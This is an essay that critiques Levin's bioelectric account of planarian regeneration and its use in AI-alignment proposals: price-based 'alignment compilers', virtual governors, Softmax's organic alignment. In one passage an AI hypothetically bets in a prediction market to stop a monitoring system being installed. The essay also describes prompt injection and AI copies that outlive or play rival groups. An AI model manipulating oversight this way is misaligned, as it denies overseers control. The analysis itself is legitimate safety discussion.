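Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. The middle piece of a worm normally grows a head at its front wound and a tail at the back. Oviedo, Morokuma and colleagues disturbed signals from gap junctions and nerves during this regrowth, and heads with new brains grew at the rear and side wounds (*Long-range neural and gap junction protein-mediated cues control polarity during planarian regeneration*, 2010). A 2016 review by Levin's group, *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, reports that two-headed worms made with a gap-junction blocker grew two heads again when researchers cut them in plain water, long after the blocker had left their bodies.

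When flatworm cells lost their coupling, they still built a head, though in the wrong place, rather than reverting to single-cell goals. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015), a short treatment with the blocker octanol led one species to regrow heads shaped like those of three others, though the worms returned to their usual shape some weeks later. *smedinx 11 is a planarian stem cell gap junction* describes a harsher intervention, in which silencing a single innexin gene in the worms' stem cells stopped regeneration. But the worms also failed to maintain their stem cells, whereas cells that had reverted to single-cell goals should have multiplied.

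The two-headed worms alone do not prove that the tissue remembers a body plan. A piece cut from the middle of such a worm has had a head on either side of it, and ordinary chemical signals left over from those heads might be enough to bring both back. *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), by Durant, Morokuma and colleagues, gives stronger evidence. The team briefly treated middle pieces with octanol. About a quarter grew two heads, while most of the others looked normal, with one head like untreated pieces. When the team cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads, so the drug had affected those worms too.

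The team found nothing unusual in these worms' tissues, stem cells or marker genes. Their voltage pattern was different, according to the university's announcement, *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms' regenerative body plan after injury* (2017), and reversing the voltage change restored normal regrowth. This is good evidence that a bioelectric network can hold something like a set point for the whole body, much as the row of two-level cells held its pattern. Chemical signals may also store part of the body plan, because silencing the gene for one of them, beta-catenin, produces two-headed worms too.

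The worm experiments provide much less evidence about merged memories. The worms appear to store a difference in voltage between cells towards the head and cells towards the tail, whereas memory anonymization involves the loss of differences between cells. Nobody tested whether any cell could tell its own signals from its neighbours'. The researchers also produced the new body plan by temporarily reducing coupling, so the experiment shows what happens to a stored pattern when cells share less, but not whether sharing created it.

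### Anaesthetics and gap junctions

Octanol can also anaesthetize animals, and Levin has said that most anaesthetics are gap-junction blockers. If they caused unconsciousness by blocking gap junctions, it would be another case of a larger Self breaking up while its cells stayed alive. Several anaesthetic gases, including halothane and isoflurane, do close gap junctions, but usually at higher doses than surgery requires.

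General anaesthetics act mainly on receptors for the brain's chemical messengers, not on gap junctions. Propofol, etomidate and sevoflurane strengthen the effect of GABA, the brain's chief inhibitory messenger, on its receptors. Ketamine, nitrous oxide and xenon mostly block NMDA receptors, which respond to the excitatory messenger glutamate. Mice with a single amino acid changed in one GABA receptor protein strongly resist propofol and etomidate, although their gap junctions are normal. The claim that anaesthetics are gap-junction blockers is true only in the sense that many of them can block gap junctions at some dose.

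Octanol also acts on ion channels, so an experiment that relies on it alone can't show that gap junctions were responsible. Oviedo and colleagues have stronger evidence because they also traced the effect to three particular innexins. Another reason for caution is that drugs that affect the mind can disturb the body's organization without acting on gap junctions. In 2025, *Universal multilayer network embedding reveals a causal link* reported that muscimol, a drug that activates GABA receptors, makes tadpole pigment cells multiply and invade other tissues.

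### Cooperation among near-identical cells

Evolutionary biologists usually explain the cooperation of body cells by their relatedness. Almost all the cells in an animal descend from one fertilized egg and carry nearly the same genes, and only the eggs or sperm pass those genes on. A liver cell that multiplies at the body's expense makes the body less likely to reproduce, which is the only way copies of the cell's genes could reach the next generation. Cancer starts when mutations make some cells different from the rest, and those that divide fastest take over. On this view, cells cooperate because they are related, and gap junctions are one of the ways they do it.

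The view that cells cooperate because they are related can be right alongside Levin's model, which concerns what maintains cooperation from one hour to the next. The two explanations conflict when cells are related but not connected, or the reverse. Biologists have made healthy mice by pushing together two early embryos from different parents, so cells do not need to be close relatives to cooperate. But the cells may be following rules that evolved in bodies where every neighbour was a relative, and the mice do not show that gap junctions maintain the cooperation.

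Flatworms are another case that relatedness does not easily explain. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (Levin, 2024) describes asexual planarians, which reproduce by splitting and so never go back to a single cell. They have built up many mutations, their cells do not all have the same number of chromosomes, and they are full of dividing stem cells, yet they resist cancer. Levin uses this to argue against the idea that the genome alone determines how a body turns out. It could equally mean that planarians are very good at removing rogue cells.

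A cleaner test would use the fact that some connexins do not dock with others. Researchers could give one connexin to half the cells of an embryo and an incompatible one to the rest, so that cells connected well within each half but not between halves. Levin's model predicts that each half would start to treat the other as part of its surroundings, and that the two would compete or build separate structures. If cells cooperate because they are related, the halves would have no reason to do this, since they would still be near-clones. If they did compete, defenders of the kinship explanation could still say that cells had evolved to use gap junctions as a sign of kinship, so the result would weaken that explanation less than it supported Levin's. If the halves still built a single normal body, gap junctions between them could not be what made them one Self.

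## Using the model to argue about AI systems that merge or split

In April 2026, Lyons and colleagues applied Levin's account of cancer to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want. They compare a misaligned AI to a cancer cell, which acts outside the signals that coordinate other cells but need not be malicious. They propose connecting AI systems and people through a "cognitive glue", Levin's term for signalling that binds competent parts into a larger agent. They mostly have prices in mind as the glue for people and AIs, in place of the bioelectricity that binds cells.

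### Misalignment as an externality

Economists call a cost that one party imposes on another without agreement an externality. Lyons and colleagues use the example of Alice, whose loud parties keep her neighbour Bob awake. Suppose the parties are worth $10 to Alice and cost Bob $20 in lost sleep. Bob can pay her $15 to stop, which leaves each of them $5 better off. If the parties are worth $20 to her and cost him only $10, he cannot offer enough, so a perfectly rational Bob puts up with the noise as his best option. One could argue that Bob has chosen the outcome in both cases and that there is therefore no externality, but the same reasoning would count things he has no power over, such as the orbit of Mars, as his choices.

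Lyons and colleagues conclude that economics has no limit on what an agent can be said to choose. They use the cognitive light cone, the largest goal an agent can pursue, as the limit, and define an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cone. Carbon monoxide is an externality for a homeowner who cannot detect it, until they buy a detector. A storm stops being an externality for someone once they have insurance.

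The definition gives the wrong answer in Bob's case. A quiet night is well within the scale of goals he pursues, so Alice's noise falls inside his cone and should not be an externality, even if he cannot stop it. To get the intended answer, we have to read "outside the cone" as "beyond what Bob can control", which is how the paper treats the detector and the insurance. Misalignment then means that an AI does things that matter to people and that they cannot control. Many people who worry about advanced AI would accept that, but they can reach it without a theory of cells. Economists also define an externality as a cost that prices leave out, and governments have taxed pollution on that basis for decades.

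Bob's externality would also disappear if he stopped caring about sleep. An AI that persuaded people to want less would therefore reduce externalities without helping anyone. Lyons and colleagues expect alignment to change people too, and suggest that it could broaden humanity's values and interests. In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, Levin, writing as mlevin77, asks how much people should let AIs change them, and says they have not settled this even for parents, friends and schools. Without an answer, the externality definition cannot be used to distinguish helping Bob from talking him out of his complaint.

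### Larger Selves and the "alignment compiler"

Lyons and colleagues see alignment as a property of a whole system of agents, and consider it meaningless to ask whether a single AI is aligned. They think alignment depends on the signals between agents, whatever the agents' values. They call it more an engineering problem of making each agent's effects register with the others than a philosophical problem of deciding which values are right.

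Responsibility for a conflict is also shared. Stopping Alice's parties harms Alice, so one could blame the conflict on her noise or on Bob's wish for silence, and economists often ask which is cheaper to change. Lyons and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI, and would attribute misalignment to the humans if changing human institutions would resolve a conflict more cheaply than reprogramming the AIs.

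This is hard to reconcile with Levin's own post, which does not use the gap-junction model. In it, he doubts that anyone can align AI to "human values", because people disagree about them too much, and he concludes that whoever aligns an AI will have to pick some preferences and state them openly. Prices do not remove the need to pick, because before Alice and Bob can bargain, somebody has to decide whether she has a right to make noise or he has a right to quiet, and that decision determines who pays.

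Lyons and colleagues also describe alignment as an expansion of the Self. A person alone on a desert island looks after little beyond food and shelter, while a person in the world economy may supply strangers on another continent. Once agents share stress, harming another agent becomes more like harming oneself, so even selfish agents act as if they followed the Golden Rule. They say the challenge is to get separate agents to merge into a larger Self and stay merged.

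They do not want people to merge as cells do, "merging memories between people and wiping their identities", because an economy depends on individuals who notice what is missing, such as a good pizza place, and supply it.

Their practical proposal is an "alignment compiler", based on an idea for central banks. Suppose a bank wants the country's total income, before adjusting for inflation, to grow by 5% a year. It opens a market in contracts that gain value when growth is above 5%. Traders who expect faster growth buy contracts, and the bank tightens its policy slightly with each purchase and loosens it with each sale. Trading settles once traders expect growth of 5%, so the bank can aim at its target without a detailed model of the economy. In an alignment compiler, AIs would trade contracts on outcomes that people want, and the trades would trigger changes in how people and AIs behave.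 The market would in effect reward AIs for honest answers about what would make them cooperate.

Traders can settle contracts on national income because governments publish it, but nobody publishes a figure for how far AIs are doing what people want, and finding a trustworthy one is a large part of the alignment problem. The market also rewards honesty only if a trader cares more about winning the bet than about what people do with the price. In an example not from the paper, an AI that doesn't want a new monitoring system watching it could bet heavily against the system in a market on whether it would prevent sabotage. If the low price persuades people not to install the system, nobody learns that the bet was wrong, and markets of this kind usually return the stakes.

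Robin Hanson, an economist and longtime advocate of prediction markets, has argued that manipulators attract informed traders to these markets, because those traders can profit by correcting the price. This is a good argument when there are many independent traders with enough money, but it is much weaker if most of the traders who understand the monitoring system are copies of the same AI.

### What a merged system is aligned to

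If alignment belongs to the system, the system must be aligned to something. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor*, a July 2026 preprint that builds on Levin's and Lyons's earlier work, argues that this is a "virtual governor", a goal that exists only in the way the parts respond to one another. The term comes from electrical grids. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current falls across the whole grid. Each generator responds to the fall by producing more power, with no information about total demand or the other generators, and the frequency recovers.

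Engineers give each generator's controller a target frequency, 50 or 60 hertz depending on the country. The parts of the power grid therefore contain the set point, and people chose it, although the preprint presents the grid's goal as one that no single component represents. This makes the grid a poor example of a goal that arises without anyone setting it, though it is still a good example of coordination through a shared signal.

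The argument for virtual governors is that parts can correct a system-wide error only if they receive a signal about it. The governor's goal is whatever the arrangement of signals and responses tends to restore. The preprint concludes that this arrangement is the only way for a decentralized system to be aligned when its parts do not represent its goals. That seems right for cells, but people and AI systems can represent shared goals by writing laws or following written instructions, so the conclusion may not apply to them.

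The preprint also cites Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting, as support. With three or more options, a voting rule that always gives a consistent group ranking and meets a few fairness conditions must copy the ranking of one voter, called the dictator. The preprint compares the virtual governor to a dictator spread across the system, but the dictator in the theorem is an actual member of the group. Voting rules that relax one of the conditions can also give consistent rankings without a dictator, so the theorem does not show that a coordinated group must have a governing preference.

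The preprint acknowledges the most troubling consequence, that a virtual governor aims at something different from what its parts aim at. No cell, for instance, is trying to build a face. By the same logic, people and AIs could form a system whose goal none of the people hold. The preprint still predicts that virtual governors will solve the alignment problem "in one sense or another", but leaves the question of what they will value to future research.

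That sense could be very weak. An economy in which AIs owned most of the wealth and outbid people for land and electricity would still have a virtual governor. Higher prices would still lead people to use less, even if that meant a family could no longer afford heating. What people want affects prices only when they have money to spend, so the richest members have the most influence over what the system does.

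The preprint's reply is that people can change the signals. Governments already tax pollution and subsidize research, much as biologists alter a flatworm's voltage pattern to change what it regrows. This works if people keep enough political control to set the taxes. The preprint adds that members take part because of incentives and can leave, which protects them from a bad governor. But its main example of leaving is a cell that turns cancerous, which is the failure that merging was supposed to prevent.

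### Softmax, Bennett and Critch

Softmax, a company founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, is trying to build AI on related ideas. They call their approach "organic alignment". Shear, who also founded Twitch and was briefly interim head of OpenAI, compares it to cells in a body or ants in a colony, where peers find roles in a greater whole but keep their individual identities. He contrasts it with the steering and control he sees at the large AI companies.

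The founders have close links to Levin. Softmax lists him as a collaborator, and Goldstein co-authored the 2025 article on games whose players can merge or split. Lyons and colleagues thank Shear for comments on their draft. In a discussion with Levin and Lyons on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, *Economics, deep learning, and basal cognition*, Bloomin describes an agent design "mostly inspired" by Levin's work and by economics.

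Bloomin wants to replace one network of perhaps 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) with many copies of a network of about a million. Each copy sees only some of the agent's inputs and has a limited supply of energy. It bets energy on what those inputs will be at the next moment and gets energy back if it wins. It can also use energy to vote on what the agent does next, so the copies that predict best gain influence. This betting market inside a single AI is closer to the price system than to gap junctions, because each copy keeps its own memory.

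Softmax's more recent work centres on simulations with many agents. In a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares Beyond Control and Steering*, Shear presents them as a way to develop AI that cares about people and can refuse harmful requests. The company has also released the Alignment League Benchmark, a set of games meant to measure how well AI agents coordinate with one another and with people. Good scores would show that agents can learn to cooperate when a game rewards it. They would not show whether the agents would keep caring about people when cooperation went unrewarded, which matters more for safety.

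Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, draws a different lesson from cancer in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (first posted in 2024). He models a system as a stack of layers, such as cells, organs and an animal, and proves that the upper layers can adapt only if the lower ones can adapt enough. In most AI systems, engineers fix the lower layers in advance. Bennett argues that when the top of a system constrains its parts too tightly, the parts may be left with no way to serve the collective, and they break away as cancer cells do. He recommends something like military mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it.

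This complicates the advice to bind AIs more closely, since binding them too tightly could cause the failure it is meant to prevent. But a cell that breaks away has old goals to fall back on because its distant ancestors lived alone, whereas a software component may stop working unless training has given it goals of its own. Bennett's theorem is also about adaptability, and an AI with more freedom can adapt better in pursuit of a bad goal as well as a good one.

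Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, started from the value of keeping agents apart. In *Boundaries*, a series of posts begun in 2022, he argued that theories of rational choice neglect the boundaries that separate a living thing, a household or a country from its surroundings. He divides the world into an agent's interior, its environment and a boundary between them that takes in information and carries out actions. If the environment still helps predict the interior's next state when the present states of the interior and the boundary are already known, some outside influence is getting in without passing through the boundary.

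Critch's argument does not depend on Levin's, but it can be used to describe what a gap junction does. If one treats a cell's surface receptors as its boundary, an open junction is a leak in that boundary, and two well-connected cells have a clear boundary only around the pair. Levin sees this as a larger agent forming. For Critch, boundaries also mark what others should respect, so the same event would be a violation if one party had not agreed to it. Agreement matters more for people than for cells, since a cell cannot agree or refuse.

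### Signals that carry a sender's name

Memory anonymization, the loss of any mark of where a signal came from, happens in cells because they cannot label a calcium ion. AI designers can choose or avoid it, since a computer can easily attach the sender's name and a cryptographic signature to a message and keep both for years. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation between Adam Omary, Roy Baumeister, and Michael Levin*, Levin suggests that beings who shared most of their memories could not "even physically entertain the thought of defecting" against each other, but AIs that kept a signed record of who had contributed what could easily consider it.

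Language models sometimes lose track of where text came from. A model reads its user's instructions and the text of a web page as one sequence, so it may follow a command hidden in the page as though the user had given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It resembles a false memory in Levin's sense, one that benefits the attacker. No larger Self forms, just as none formed when tumour cells passed an alarm molecule to astrocytes in the brain. AI developers treat this confusion as a flaw and train models to keep sources apart.

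Researchers have also connected models more directly. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each piece of text in a key-value cache, which it uses when it writes. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to translate one model's cache and blend it into another's. The second model then answered a question using both. In the first version of the paper, its average accuracy was 8.5% to 10.5% higher than that of the individual models. Compared with having the models communicate in text, this method was about 3% to 5% more accurate and about twice as fast.

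The method resembles a gap junction, though the paper doesn't make this comparison. The signal passes from inside one model to inside another without going through text, and after blending, nothing marks which part came from the sender. The connecting network also learns which of the receiving model's layers to let the signal into, much as a gap junction opens and closes.

The experiment shows that sharing internal states can make a model more capable. It provides no evidence about merged goals, because both models were working on the same question and their goals didn't conflict. Information also travelled in only one direction, and neither model's parameters changed. One could test for merging by giving the two models conflicting instructions and letting each send its states to the other. If they arrived at a joint aim and both kept pursuing it despite interference, Levin's model would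 have some support outside biology. If one adopted the other's aim, the result would look more like prompt injection.

### Copies, prices and people

The cells of a body usually die together, so each has a stake in the body's survival. An AI system can leave a copy of itself elsewhere before it joins a group, and the copy survives if the group fails. It can also join two rival groups at once. Shared signals would not by themselves give such a system a reason to protect either group.

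Copies of a model might still cooperate very well with each other. Most evolutionary biologists think cells cooperate because they are near-clones, and if that's right, a thousand copies of one model might do the same. People would be unrelated to the copies, and could find a group of AIs that had merged successfully harder to influence than the same AIs working separately.

Bloomin's answer is to create kinship artificially. During training, an agent would receive part of the reward whenever something good happened to its "kin", which it would recognize by a marker. He regards two agents with identical goals as one agent with "a really bad cognitive architecture", because it has to learn to send messages to itself. In principle, training with these shared rewards could make people kin to an AI. But Bloomin also points out that the rewards stop when training ends. The agent then keeps helping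 whoever carries the marker, and somebody can move the marker to anyone. His method depends on agents telling others apart, whereas gap junctions are supposed to work by preventing that.

Prices do not merge people, since shoppers know that a price comes from outside themselves. Lyons and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets people cooperate and remain individuals. But it also weakens their analogy between prices and gap junctions. If prices can coordinate billions of people who keep their own memories, then large-scale coordination does not require merging, and the case for prices rests on economics and gets little support from gap junctions.

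Tighter coupling also has dangers. *Pathologies of alignment*, an essay Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from a blogger's ideas, describes an AI that reflects people's shared opinions back to them so well that their differences disappear. The result resembles the "homogenous soup" that Levin warns of in tissues.

In his conversation with Levin, the social psychologist Roy Baumeister agrees that small things keep joining into larger systems, but doubts that single cells become an embryo by the same process that joins people into groups and nations. People gain from groups through the division of labour and economies of scale, and can understand those gains. He also describes the corporation as a useful legal fiction. It protects investors' homes and savings if a venture fails, and nobody needs to believe that it has a mind.

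Levin replies that experiments should decide whether a group is an agent, and he does not assume that a group of people has greater cognitive capacity than one person. He suggests testing whether a group can learn something that none of its members has learned. His example is a rat that learns to press a lever for food. The cells that touch the lever are not the cells that receive the food, yet the rat connects the two. His lab once tried to train an ant colony as a single unit, but did not finish the project. Researchers could run a similar test on a mixed group of people and AIs by showing the action to some members and the reward to others. They would also have to check that the members had not passed the information to one member who worked out the answer, since they could do that through ordinary communication without forming a larger Self.
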